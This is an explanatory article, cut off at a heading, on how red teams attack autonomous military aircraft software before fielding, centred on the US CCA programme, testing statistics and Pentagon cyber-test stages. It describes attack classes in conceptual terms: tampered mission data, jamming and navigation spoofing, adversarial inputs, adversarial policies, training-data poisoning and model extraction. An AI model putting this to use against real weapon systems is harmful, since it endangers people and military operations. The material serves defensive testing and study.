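# Red teaming of military autonomous aircraft software before fielding

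## Autonomous military aircraft and the teams that try to break them

An autonomous military aircraft is an uncrewed aircraft whose own software flies it and carries out at least part of its mission. A person gives it tasks but does not steer it. Air forces want such aircraft because they should cost less than crewed fighters and put no pilot at risk. But the software does much of a pilot's work, which gives an enemy a new target to corrupt, blind or outguess. Military organisations therefore assign red teams, which attack a system as an enemy would, to find its weaknesses before a real enemy does. This is cheapest to do early, while the aircraft is a prototype and its makers can still change it.

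Most of the public record is American, and much of it concerns the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), a programme for uncrewed jets that fly with crewed fighters. The first two designs are the FQ-42, from the drone maker General Atomics, and the FQ-44, from the defence company Anduril. Prototype names start with a Y, as in YFQ-42A. Australia has a comparable aircraft, Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat. The Air Force is part of the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, which President Trump renamed the Department of War in 2025.

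### The parts of the aircraft

The familiar part is the airframe, a jet with an engine, fuel, sensors and weapons, but no cockpit. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that both designs have fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. The price is classified. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter purchasing, has said only that it is below the goal of a third of the price of an F-35, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* (2026).

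The aircraft are flown by two layers of software. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft flying safely and carries out basic manoeuvres. Mission autonomy determines how to carry out the assigned task, such as patrolling or intercepting. *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), a set of U.S. Air Force briefing slides, assigns flight autonomy to the airframe builder and mission autonomy to a supplier that may be a different company. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, an Air Force commander who works on tactics for Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), called mission autonomy "essentially the pilot in the seat" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*. The comparison is a little loose, because a human pilot also keeps the aircraft from stalling, which flight autonomy does on a CCA.

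Both layers depend on sensors. Satellite navigation and motion sensors supply the aircraft's own position and attitude, while radar, infrared sensors or cameras detect what is around it. Data links carry orders to the aircraft and reports back. Brigadier General Houston Cantwell, who moved from the F-16 to a large surveillance drone, recalled in *Piloting Unmanned Aircraft with a Computer Mouse* (2021) that he had never worried about going "lost-link" in the fighter. A CCA can in principle carry on after losing its link because its mission software is on board, but nobody can then call it back.

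The human supervisor may sit on the ground or in another aircraft. In one test, an operator on the ground sent commands to a YFQ-42A, which carried them out for more than four hours, according to *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* on Open Arsenal, the Air Force's public portal for technical standards. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, October 2026) describes a fighter pilot giving an Anduril jet high-level directives from the cockpit. *Cockpit or Command Center*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, favours the cockpit where plans must change quickly and a command centre where many aircraft must act together. Cockpit control needs fast, high-capacity links close to the fighting, where an enemy's jammers are also likely to be.

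### One company's software in another company's aircraft

In a closed design, the company that built the aircraft also controls its software, so the government has to go back to that company for every change. The Air Force wants to buy the CCA's mission autonomy separately from the aircraft, using the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard for how mission software and aircraft exchange information. The general idea is old, and *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025), from Congress's audit office, GAO, compares it to a wall socket, which accepts any brand of appliance with the right plug.

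A consortium that includes the Air Force writes the standard interfaces and some reference code, and supplies a software development kit. Companies use the kit to write mission behaviours, which the airframe builder then combines with its own flight autonomy, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. Put simply, the mission software sends a request in the standard format (go to this point, at this height), and the aircraft's own control system calculates how to fly there. Status comes back the same way. The supervisor's orders arrive through connections to command and control.

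The gain in speed is large, at least in the laboratory. In August 2025, Colonel John Dayton, the officer responsible for these architectures, said that replacing a human-machine interface took under five hours, down from four months (Taylor, 2025, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says*). In February 2026, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* announced that two pairings had begun semi-autonomous flight testing: RTX Collins's Sidekick software on the YFQ-42 and Shield AI's software on the YFQ-44. But Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* noted that Anduril and Shield AI had not yet flown together. They soon did, and a YFQ-44A switched from Shield AI's Hivemind to Anduril's own Lattice in mid-flight. By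 November, Hivemind had flown Collaborative Combat Aircraft in formation and through tactics for fighting beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*).

All of this is evidence that the software is portable, but it doesn't show whether the software can withstand an attack. The architecture can both help and hurt security. Data enter a component through its interfaces, so an attacker can try to insert bad data at any of them. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) illustrated this with a drawing of a fictitious weapon and the many interfaces that could serve as pathways into it. An enemy can also read at least some of the plans for A-GRA, because the Air Force published the technical standards in July 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*).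 Acquisition officials had already warned GAO that publicly available interfaces may help adversaries find and exploit vulnerabilities. The *MOSA Implementation Guidebook* (2025), the Department of Defense's manual for modular open systems, acknowledges that software cybersecurity "can be challenging" in such designs. Companies used to protect the traffic between modules with proprietary software, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to let rivals replace the modules.

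According to Aviation Week, the Air Force, Navy, Marine Corps and Special Operations Command have agreed on a common baseline for autonomy, architecture and data link. A flaw in that baseline could then be present in all of their aircraft.

There is still a good case for the architecture. Open standards let friendly engineers look for mistakes too, and secrecy was never much protection against a state that steals documents. A-GRA also separates mission software from safety-critical flight software so that updates can be frequent without endangering the aircraft's basic safety, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. This separation should also stop a corrupted mission module from flying the jet into the ground. It does much less against a module whose commands are safe to fly but wrong for the mission, such as level flight to the wrong place.

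### From prototype to fielding

A new aircraft normally passes through several kinds of trial. Builders make prototypes to find out whether the design works at all. In experimentation, military users try the prototypes to learn what they are good for and what tactics suit them. In developmental testing, which runs through design and prototyping, testers look for faults and measure performance. Operational testing checks whether the system is fit for service by having typical users operate it in realistic conditions. Fielding, the delivery of working aircraft to ordinary units, comes last. Different offices send red teams at different points in this process.

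Developmental testing is meant to find faults like the one that caused a YFQ-42A to crash shortly after takeoff on 6 April 2026. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss, and a safety review blamed an autopilot miscalculation involving its weight and balance, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026), the company's president said the autopilot was a new design. Flights resumed on 21 May after software changes. The fault occurred without enemy action and was in the flight autonomy, the layer that the architecture isolates as safety-critical.

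In the Pentagon's standard pathway for major weapons, as GAO describes it, a programme matures its technology, develops the full system and then produces it, with a formal decision before each phase. A faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, aims to field a usable prototype within five years. In practice the stages overlap, and in the CCA programme they overlap a good deal. The Air Force created an Experimental Operations Unit to work out tactics during development instead of afterwards, an approach its officers discuss in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force*. In February 2026, Air Force Materiel Command announced a new phase of developmental testing, for weapons. Four months later the Air Force signed contracts covering full development and production together. This overlap shortens the time in which problems found by a red team can be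 fixed at low cost. Fixing a weakness in an onboard computer would have required only a design change in 2025, but may require reworking finished aircraft in 2028.

As of early December 2026, the Air Force has chosen the aircraft but not the software that will fly their missions. On 17 June it awarded development and production contracts for the FQ-42 and FQ-44, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. It put six companies in a pool for mission autonomy, gave funded options to Anduril, RTX Collins and Shield AI, and plans to pick a primary supplier by summer 2027. Aviation Week reported in June that the production award would follow in fiscal 2027, once the budget became law. DefenseScoop puts the budget request at $996.5 million, plus $150 million for advance procurement. The Air Force wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of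 the decade and about 1,000 eventually. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, give an interim goal of at least 500 by 2032 and reported on 3 December that four prototypes had just flown from Nevada to Florida for the programme's first large exercise. The first operational jets should arrive toward the end of the decade.

### Red teams, blue teams and threat models

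The term "red team" comes from Cold War games and planning exercises, in which blue stood for the United States and its allies and red for the Soviet side. By the early 1960s, American defence analysts were using it for people assigned to think and act as the opponent. Computer security specialists soon took up the practice. In the early 1970s an Air Force team broke into Multics, an operating system with an unusually good reputation for security, and in 1997 a National Security Agency red team got into Pentagon networks using tools publicly available on the internet. Fighter pilots trained in a similar way from the 1970s, when aggressor squadrons began using Soviet tactics against American crews in exercises.

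The term "red teaming" came into use late in artificial intelligence. Researchers showed in 2013 that tiny changes to a picture could make a trained image classifier mislabel it, and by about 2022 AI companies were using the term for attempts to get harmful answers from chatbots. This usage is somewhat looser than the military one, because people who probe a chatbot often have no particular enemy in mind, while a military red team starts from one.

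The blue team builds, operates or defends the system under attack. The two sides agree on the system under test, which may be all or part of the aircraft, its software and the supporting equipment. Their agreement should include a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what access the attacker has and what the attacker wants. Readers need this to judge how serious a result is. Taking control of the aircraft is alarming if the red team began outside the fence with a radio, but much less so if the blue team had given it the passwords. Sharing passwords can still be sensible when the aim is to find faults quickly.

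### Four targets on one patrol

In a hypothetical mission, two CCAs patrol a box of airspace over the sea, well ahead of an F-22. The F-22's pilot has ordered them to identify and report whatever enters the box, but has kept the decision to fire. A ground crew loaded the mission data before takeoff. An enemy who wants to get an aircraft through the box can attack four quite different things.

The oldest target is the computers, including those on the aircraft, the ground equipment and the suppliers' networks. The threat model here is an intruder who has reached a maintenance computer and wants to create an unnoticed gap in the patrol. The intruder alters the mission data to move the patrol area forty kilometres east. Both jets fly normally and report no problems, while the enemy comes through the area they should have been patrolling. The flight autonomy software raises no alarm because the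 wrong area is as safe to fly in as the right one.

Attackers can use electronic warfare against the sensors and links, jamming or deceiving radios, radar and satellite navigation. They need a transmitter within range but no access to the computers. If the enemy jams the link, the F-22's pilot has only outdated information, and an order to turn back never arrives. False navigation signals could produce the same misplaced patrol as the altered data, and an engineer inspecting every line of code afterwards would find no fault.

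Even if the navigation and the link work and the camera takes an accurate picture of the intruder, a trained model still has to label what is in the picture. A trained model is software that learned from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Markings on the intruder could make the model label it an airliner. Sensor data or physical objects designed to make a trained model err are called adversarial inputs. This attack requires more of the attacker, who needs to know something about the model or to have built a similar one.

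The tactics that the software has learned are an unusual target because an attacker can exploit them without anything in the aircraft malfunctioning. Engineers can train mission software by reinforcement learning, in which the software learns by trial and error to earn a reward, often in simulation. It acquires habits that won against the opponents it practised with. For example, if two patrolling jets have learned to turn together toward the nearest contact, an enemy who has watched enough patrols can send one aircraft to draw them off and a second through the space they leave. In the laboratory, researchers can train an opponent to find such habits automatically. The opponent's learned behaviour is called an adversarial policy, which exploits a particular trained agent and may be useless against any other.

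These flaws need different repairs. A software patch fixes the vulnerability in the maintenance computer but doesn't help against jamming, which calls for other radios or another means of navigation. More varied training images may help the model that wrongly detected an airliner. Retraining the jets against the decoy trick may remove that weakness but create a new one. The CCA's exposure to attacks on its trained models and learned tactics depends on how much of the mission autonomy its suppliers trained and how much they wrote by hand. Anduril, RTX Collins and Shield AI have published little about that.

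## How attacking a system differs from verifying it

The two jets that patrolled the wrong area of sea would have passed most ordinary tests, because the intruder had changed their mission data, not their software. Aerospace engineers have several established ways to check such software, but none of them tests quite the same thing as a red team does.

| Method | Question | Who picks the test cases | What a pass means |
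|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the system meet its written specification? | Engineers, from the requirements | It met the requirements in the conditions tested |
| Validation | Does it do what its users need in its real setting? | Testers and users, from expected missions | It did the job in those missions |
| Formal proof | Can the software ever break a stated property? | Nobody, because the proof covers every input in its model | The property holds as long as the assumptions do |
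| Hazard analysis | How could control of the aircraft go wrong, even with every part working? | Analysts, from a diagram of who controls what | The analysts know of no hazard that they have left untreated |
| Red teaming | Can an enemy with this much access make the mission fail? | The attackers, who change their plan as they learn | This team did not succeed in the time it had |

### Specifications, users and proofs

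Verification checks a system against its specification. If the specification requires the aircraft to stay within 200 metres of its patrol box, testers fly or simulate the patrol in a range of winds, measure the distance and compare it with the limit. The quality of the specification therefore limits what verification can show. Requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, inconsistent or untestable, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual mainly for government test teams. If the specification covers crosswinds and engine failure but omits corrupted mission data, testers working from it will not test for that problem.

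Validation checks whether a system can do the job its users need done. The guidebook gives the example of an autonomous aircraft that navigates by GPS and was designed for surveillance in a low-intensity conflict. If commanders then needed it in a war where GPS was unavailable, it would still meet its specification but might be useless. Validation can include an enemy, but test planners usually decide beforehand what that enemy will do, so that they can repeat the trial and compare results. A red team drops a plan that isn't working and tries another, which makes it a better imitation of an enemy but makes its results harder to compare from one year to the next.

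Formal methods use proofs instead of test cases. An engineer states a property in logic, for instance that the software never passes on a command to descend below a minimum height, and proves that it holds for every input. In model checking, a computer checks every state of a finite model of the system. In theorem proving, engineers build the proof with an interactive tool. Because the proof covers every input, including malicious ones, it shows that no input an enemy devises can violate the property, which no amount of testing can show.

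An enemy can still attack anything the proof assumed. The proof about minimum height concerns the height the software received from its sensors, so if someone deceives those sensors, the property can hold while the aircraft flies into the sea. According to the guidebook, formal verification also needs scarce specialists, becomes very expensive for large systems and is poorly suited to complex physical interactions. Trained models are also difficult to verify because it is hard to state the properties they should satisfy. For example, nobody has defined in logic what an airliner looks like, which a proof about a model labelling airliners would need. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried formal verification on an uncrewed helicopter and had a red team attack it.

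### What a thousand clean flights show

Most of an autonomous aircraft's behavior cannot be proved correct, so testers have to sample it. The possible combinations of weather, terrain, clutter, friendly forces and enemy actions could easily number in the billions or trillions, according to the Department of Defense guidebook. A simulator that ran a million different missions a day would need more than 2,700 years to run a trillion.

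Sampling can still support a firm statement about the average failure rate. If each flight fails independently with probability *q*, the chance that *n* flights all go well is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *q* that makes this chance 5%, since any higher rate would make a clean record even less likely. That value is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 flights without a failure, the bound is about 0.3%, or one flight in 333. Lowering it to one in a million would take three million flights without a failure, or over 800 years at ten flights a day.

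Medical researchers use the same "rule of three" for side effects that nobody saw in a drug trial. It first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* pairs the rule with a question about how thorough the detection methods were. Aircraft testers should ask this too, because a flight is recorded as clean when nobody notices a failure, and nobody noticed that the two jets were in the wrong place.

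The bound also holds only for conditions drawn in the same way as those in the trials. A thousand flights over the Mojave Desert provide little evidence of how the software would perform on a winter patrol over the Baltic. Those flights also covered only one version of the software. Strictly speaking, the count starts again with each update, unless engineers can argue that the change could not have affected what the earlier flights tested.

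An enemy can make a rare software failure common by deliberately creating the conditions that trigger it. Suppose the mission software makes a serious mistake when two contacts cross at one particular angle while the aircraft is turning, and this happens by chance on one flight in a million. The chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 test flights is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.1%. The problem would hardly matter in peacetime, since a fleet of a thousand aircraft, each flying a hundred times a year, would meet it about once a decade. But an enemy who knows about the angle can send two aircraft across at that angle on every raid, raising the failure rate to close to 100% with no change in the software.

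Some rare flaws stay rare in war because an enemy probably can't produce their triggers, such as an unusual pattern of heat inside the aircraft's processor. A red team's time is better spent on flaws that an enemy could trigger through a radio, a network, a painted surface or a manoeuvre. Although no number of clean flights can prove that the software has no flaws, one repeatable demonstration proves that a flaw exists, so the team doesn't need statistics to report it.

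### Tests that look for trouble

Ordinary testers also go beyond typical missions. In boundary testing, they use software to search for the conditions where a model's behaviour reaches a limit or changes sharply. If the jets turn left toward a contact at 9.0 kilometres but right toward the same contact at 8.9, that range is a good place to use real flights. Search algorithms can look for such conditions across very large numbers of simulated missions. The simulation has to represent the real aircraft well enough, or the testers will find boundaries that don't apply to it.

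Failure-path testing checks how software responds when something goes wrong. Testers feed it invalid data, slow down the network, fill the memory or crash a process. Fuzz testing, a common technique, sends a program many malformed inputs. Good software logs the error, falls back on something simpler and loses its abilities gradually. Testers automate as many of these cases as they can and rerun them whenever the code changes.

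Red teams use some of the same tools, but they use them as an opponent with a goal would. In a failure-path test, testers cut the data link and record whether the aircraft follows its lost-link procedure. A red team would learn the procedure first, then cut the link when following it correctly would leave a gap in the patrol. The behavior that passes the failure-path test would then give the red team the gap it wanted.

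A table in the Department of Defense guidebook matches test methods to the problems they help with, and it separates attacking a system from verifying it. Boundary testing and failure-path testing appear under safety and test coverage but not under exploitable vulnerabilities, although the text on failure paths does mention security. Adversarial testing appears under exploitable vulnerabilities but not under safety or coverage. This separation seems right, because a team that spends weeks on the few conditions that would do the most harm is poorly suited to checking all the others.

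The guidebook says that most autonomous military systems will have vulnerabilities that come from their networks or their AI. Enemies can cut or falsify the data links, and adversarial inputs can easily fool trained models. There may also be no human operator to notice that the information makes no sense. A programme that neglects these problems may get a system that looks effective in controlled tests of its parts but fails in realistic conditions. The guidebook also says that few proven test techniques exist for these problems, and it recommends thirteen methods that may help, including adversarial testing.

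Its account of adversarial testing is only about two pages long. Testers use simulated enemy forces and hostile AI to probe for weaknesses, then work out how a successful attack would affect the mission. They should repeat the probing as they learn more about the system, vary the type of attack and check the inner layers of defence as well as the outermost one. The drawbacks include the cost of people and equipment, and the wear on aircraft that repeatedly fly hostile scenarios.

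The most serious drawback on the list is that the testers' assumptions about the enemy may be wrong. This is hard to avoid because, according to the guidebook's section on data, other countries hide their plans and tactics and mislead American observers. A threat model for a future war is therefore partly guesswork, and a red team that faithfully imitates the wrong enemy may miss what the real one would do.

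The guidebook's advice is sound but lacks detail, and the guidebook is not a directive. Its pages on adversarial testing set no minimum effort and no standard for the attackers' skill, and the only further reading listed there is a 2018 paper on simulated tests of autonomous vehicles. A programme that used a skilled team for six months and one that used three people for a week could both follow the advice and report that they had done adversarial testing.

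### What a failed attack proves

Suppose the red team goes home having found nothing serious. This is some evidence that the system is sound, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives its strength. Let *p* be the probability, before the exercise, that the system has a serious flaw. Let *d* be the probability that this team would find the flaw if it were there. The team comes back empty-handed either because there is no flaw, with probability 1 − *p*, or because there is one and the team missed it, with probability *p*(1 − *d*). These add up to 1 − *pd*. The chance that a flaw remains is therefore

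*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

With *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.6, the formula gives 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. For example, if fifty of a hundred aircraft designs have a serious flaw and the team finds thirty of those fifty, it gives a clean report to the other seventy designs, twenty of which are flawed.

| Chance of a flaw beforehand | Chance it remains if *d* = 0.1 | If *d* = 0.6 | If *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
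| 10% | 9% | 4% | 1% |
| 50% | 47% | 29% | 9% |
| 90% | 89% | 78% | 47% |

When a weak team finds no flaw, the odds that one exists barely change. Even when an excellent team finds none, the odds are still nearly even if the system probably had a flaw before the test. The bottom row may well apply to new software that nobody has attacked before, if the guidebook is right that most autonomous systems will have vulnerabilities.

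A second red team helps only if it can find flaws the first would miss. If it also has a 0.6 chance of finding a flaw that exists, independent of the first team's result, a second clean report cuts the probability that a flaw remains from 29% to about 14%. If it has the same training, tools and two weeks as the first team, it will tend to miss the same flaws, and the probability may barely change.

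The formula depends heavily on *d*, which is rarely known. Measuring it requires knowing how many flaws the team missed, and people usually learn of those later, from another team, an accident or an enemy. A programme could plant some flaws and count how many the team finds. This is worth doing, but the planted flaws will be of kinds somebody had already thought of.

Searchers for lost aircraft have the same difficulty. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they used Bayes' rule to look for the airliner, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. They divided the probability among thousands of possible positions and, after each failed search, reduced it most where the search should have found the wreckage if it were there. They note that searchers often have to guess how good their sensors are because nobody has tested them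 against the object they are looking for.

A programme office that concludes software has no flaws because a red team found none is assuming that the team was certain to find any flaw that existed. The search for Air France Flight 447 shows the danger of that assumption. In 2009, two ships listened for the flight recorders' beacons for 31 days and heard nothing. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) remarks that this search seems to have passed over the crash site. The wreck was found in April 2011, a week into a new search, but it would have been missed if planners had ruled out the area where the ships had listened.

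The value of *d* also varies with the flaw and with the team. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six exercises in which people or other software attacked AI models, mainly chatbots. Some attackers with limited time kept returning to one type of harm because it was easy to provoke, and types that took more work may have gone untested. Subject experts with more time chose other risks and explored them in more detail. On an aircraft, a short exercise would probably have a high *d* for a default password and a low one for a trick that takes months of watching the jets fly, which a foreign air force has time to do.

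### A hazard analysis before a neural network flew

Engineers can also look for problems on paper, before anyone attacks or flies anything. The Pentagon's guidebook recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats an accident as a failure of control that can happen even when no part breaks. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls the aircraft and what information comes back. They ask how each command could do harm if it is not given, given when it shouldn't be, given too early or too late, or continued for too long or too short a time. Then they work out what could cause each of these cases.

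*STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) illustrates the method with an uncrewed jet coming in to land with little fuel. Its software breaks off the landing because it has estimated that the crosswind is too strong, using the aircraft's sideways drift higher up rather than a measurement at the landing site. The remote operator has a report that the wind on the ground is fine, so he or she expects the jet to land and doesn't order it to until fuel is critically low. Every component has worked as its designers intended, so a verification team testing them one at a time could have passed them all.

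Ryan Bowers, an Air Force flight-test engineer, and John Thomas of MIT used this method on a real aircraft, the XQ-58A Valkyrie, a large uncrewed jet. Engineers had trained neural networks to fly it by reinforcement learning in simulation. The networks took in the aircraft's state, its safety limits and nearby objects, and issued commands for roll rate, throttle and normal acceleration, which is roughly how hard the aircraft pulls up or pushes down. Two completely separate programmes had developed the jet and the networks.

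The test team already had three layers of protection. The jet clipped commands that exceeded fixed limits and switched the network off if the aircraft flew too fast, too slow, too high or too low. The network was trained to stay within the limits and would disable itself if it crossed them. The remote pilot could also disable it at any time. According to MIT AeroAstro's *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*, the analysis came after the normal airworthiness and safety reviews and before the flight. It took three sessions totaling eleven days, including training.

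The analysts assumed that the neural network "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the protections would still work, without trying to understand the network itself. This is close to how a red team thinks, because a network that could do anything could act as if an enemy controlled it. But they considered only what such an enemy could do through the network's own commands. An intruder who could alter the safety limits would require a different threat model.

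Several of the protections were weaker than they looked. The limiters checked each command separately, so they would let through a dangerous combination of roll and pull if each command was acceptable on its own. They also kept no record of earlier commands, so they would not have stopped commands that swung back and forth more and more violently. The team could not easily change the heights and speeds at which the jet switched the network off, so they could test this mechanism only by flying at the real limits. The remote pilot could not directly see whether the network was in control, because the display showed only that "autonomy mode" was on, which did not always mean the network was flying the jet. A scripted manoeuvre for handing the aircraft safely back to the pilot introduced new risks.

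The team found 50 further safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures, according to the Department of Defense guidebook. On 25 July 2023, the networks flew the jet in a successful three-hour sortie in Florida, as ASDNews' *AFRL AI Agents Successfully Pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie Uncrewed Jet Aircraft* (2023) reported.

The flight is very weak evidence that the analysis worked, because after one clean flight the exact form of the calculation above puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 95%. The list of findings is much better evidence. Anyone can check from the design that a limiter that examines one command at a time will miss a bad combination, and the ordinary reviews had not caught this flaw. But nobody knows how many of the 50 issues would have caused an accident, or how many others the team missed. The method gives no probabilities, and its results depend considerably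 on who takes part.

The 49 changes were to procedures because the jet's design was already fixed. Bowers and Thomas describe some of the remedies as "band-aids" and recommend doing the analysis during design. Requiring the pilot to watch for violent oscillation is a poor substitute for a limiter that prevents it, especially on an aircraft that may lose its link to the pilot.

The standard method may also be poorly suited to trained software. Senczyszyn (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process*, calls it "not sufficient" for reinforcement learning. An analyst can diagram the parts of traditional control software and examine them separately, but a trained agent goes from observations to actions in one step. An extended version of the method breaks the task into phases, disturbs the agent's inputs to see where it is sensitive, and feeds the hazards back into training. So far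 its developers have demonstrated it on drone navigation and landing, which are less demanding than air combat.

Hazard analysts and red teams can use each other's work. The analysts' diagram of controls and feedback shows the red team which signals matter most, and their accident scenarios are starting points for attack plans. In the landing example, an enemy who could falsify the wind report would not have to tamper with the aircraft. If an attack works but appears nowhere in the analysis, the diagram is missing something.

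### When red teaming becomes theatre

The main criticism of red teaming comes from people who have watched the AI industry adopt it. Feffer and colleagues found no agreement on what AI red teaming was for, what it should examine or what should happen afterwards. Organisations published examples of harmful behaviour in only half of the six cases the researchers studied. The researchers write that firms may well benefit from such exercises in private, but that presenting red teaming as the answer to every possible risk verges on "security theater", which reassures people without protecting them much.

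Feffer and colleagues studied chatbots, but military aircraft programmes have similar incentives. A programme office that needs a clean report before a production decision has reasons to prefer a short exercise, a narrow threat model and a team that doesn't make trouble. Secrecy makes this harder to catch, because outsiders see only that an exercise took place. Feffer and colleagues also repeat an older warning from computer security that red teaming is not an audit. People who think they are being graded tend to share less about where the weak points might be.

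*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) calls a red-team exercise "performative" unless the organisation tracks the findings, decides which matter most, fixes those and checks that the fixes have caused no new problems. The paper also argues that red teams should challenge a design's assumptions from the start instead of joining only once the product exists. At that early stage, a red team could ask whether the aircraft should trust an unsigned mission file at all.

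Defenders of red teaming can accept nearly all of this. Majumdar and colleagues call it a small part of a larger set of tools, and the calculations above support that view. A thousand sampled flights bound the rate of ordinary failures but would very probably miss the one-in-a-million trigger. A red team may find that trigger and still learn almost nothing about how often the aircraft fails in fog. Engineers can also turn each successful attack into an automated test that they rerun after every update, so that the next red team doesn't spend time finding the same flaw.

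Verification and red teaming both have to continue after fielding. The Pentagon's guidebook recommends red teaming aircraft already in service, because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the worst failures are very rare. By then, enemies will also have had time to watch the aircraft fly.

Feffer and colleagues list questions whose answers can distinguish a serious exercise from a show. The questions cover the version of the system, the threat model, the attackers' skills and time, what would count as success, and who is responsible for repairs. A sceptical reader of a red team's report could start with the threat model and the number of weeks the attackers had, which give a rough idea of *d*, and then look for the date when somebody attacked the repaired system again.

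## Which offices attack the aircraft, and at what stage

The Pentagon splits the job of attacking a new aircraft between offices. The programme office, which buys the aircraft, arranges the early attacks and uses them to improve the design. An operational test agency, independent of the programme office, runs the later ones to judge whether the aircraft is fit for war. The office that sends a red team largely determines how many weeks the team gets and how much it knows when it starts.

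The Pentagon's older guidebook divided cybersecurity testing into six phases, from understanding the requirements to a final mock attack. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (Manual 5000.103), which took effect on 25 February 2026, keeps much of the same work but arranges it as a loop of planning, preparing, executing, evaluating and reporting. Teams repeat the loop when the design, the software or the threat changes. The manual covers prototypes and experiments, including experimental aircraft, even if they are not yet formal purchasing programmes.

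The stages still follow a rough order.

| Stage | Who attacks | What they start with | Who gets the findings | Who can act on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study and mapping | A working group, on paper | Designs, parts lists, intelligence reports | Programme manager and designers | Programme manager, by changing the design or contract |
| Contractor tests | The company's testers, with government observers | Whatever the company has | Company and programme office | Programme manager, by refusing the product |
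| Cooperative assessment | A government cyber test team | The developer's help, and the aircraft itself if possible | Programme manager, security officials, later testers | Security official, by refusing permission to operate |
| Adversarial assessment | A cyber red team working with the operational test agency | What a realistic enemy could obtain | Those above, plus the Pentagon's testing director | Decision authority, by withholding approval |

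### Attacks on paper

The first stage comes before there is anything to attack. The programme manager has to set up a cyber working group before the programme office asks companies for bids. The group reads the draft requirements and points out any that nobody could test, such as "The aircraft shall be secure." A tester could check a more specific requirement, such as "The aircraft shall detect an altered mission file before takeoff."

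The group then maps the attack surface, meaning all the places where an enemy could attack the system. The Department of War manual's long checklist for this includes data links and other radio signals, suppliers, the computers companies use to write the software, and the older wiring standards for connecting equipment inside a vehicle. For trained models, the group should consider whether an enemy could corrupt the training data or the model's internal values (data poisoning), or copy the model (extraction). It also works out which parts are most critical to the mission.

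The risk assessment includes a kind of wargame in which people who think like attackers talk through a mission with defenders, operators and design engineers. If the mission is two jets patrolling over the sea, someone playing the enemy might propose altering the mission data file to move the patrol area. An engineer would explain whether the aircraft checks the file, and an operator would estimate how long the jets could patrol the wrong place before anyone noticed. The group writes up the attack scenarios, ranks the suspected weaknesses and recommends what to fix or test.

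The assessment is cheap, but its findings are guesses until somebody tries the attacks on real equipment. Designers may also talk the group out of attacks that the designers believe are impossible. The manual partly addresses both problems by requiring later test teams to check the assessment's findings and look for other vulnerabilities. The assessment should "inform, and not limit" their work.

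The working group also helps write the contract, which largely determines how much later attackers can see. The contract should give the government access to the company's laboratories, software development systems and digital models of the aircraft, but rights to the source code, or to take the software apart, are listed only "if applicable". This qualification could matter a great deal for CCA, because the mission autonomy may come from a company with trade secrets to protect. Reim (2020), in *US Air Force grapples with vexing problem of AI spoofing*, distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker has some access to the program and understands how it works, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker has to probe it from outside. A test team without the code can still attack the software as a black box, but it will probably find less in the same time.

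### The company tests its own work

Contractors attack their own components and prototypes before delivery. Under the Department of War manual, government staff must at least observe all of these cyber tests. Contractors must also hand over their test data and show that their repairs work.

The manual is less clear about how independent these testers must be. It calls for test teams independent of the system's development, but its glossary allows a team to come from the developer. The two provisions are compatible if the developer uses employees who had no part in the design. These employees can be excellent at finding faults and may know the product better than any outsider, but their employer has a financial interest in delivering it.

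When the product arrives, a government team tests it again and recommends accepting it or sending it back. The programme manager, who is also responsible for the schedule, makes the decision. This is the first stage at which a successful attack can delay an aircraft.

### Cooperative assessments

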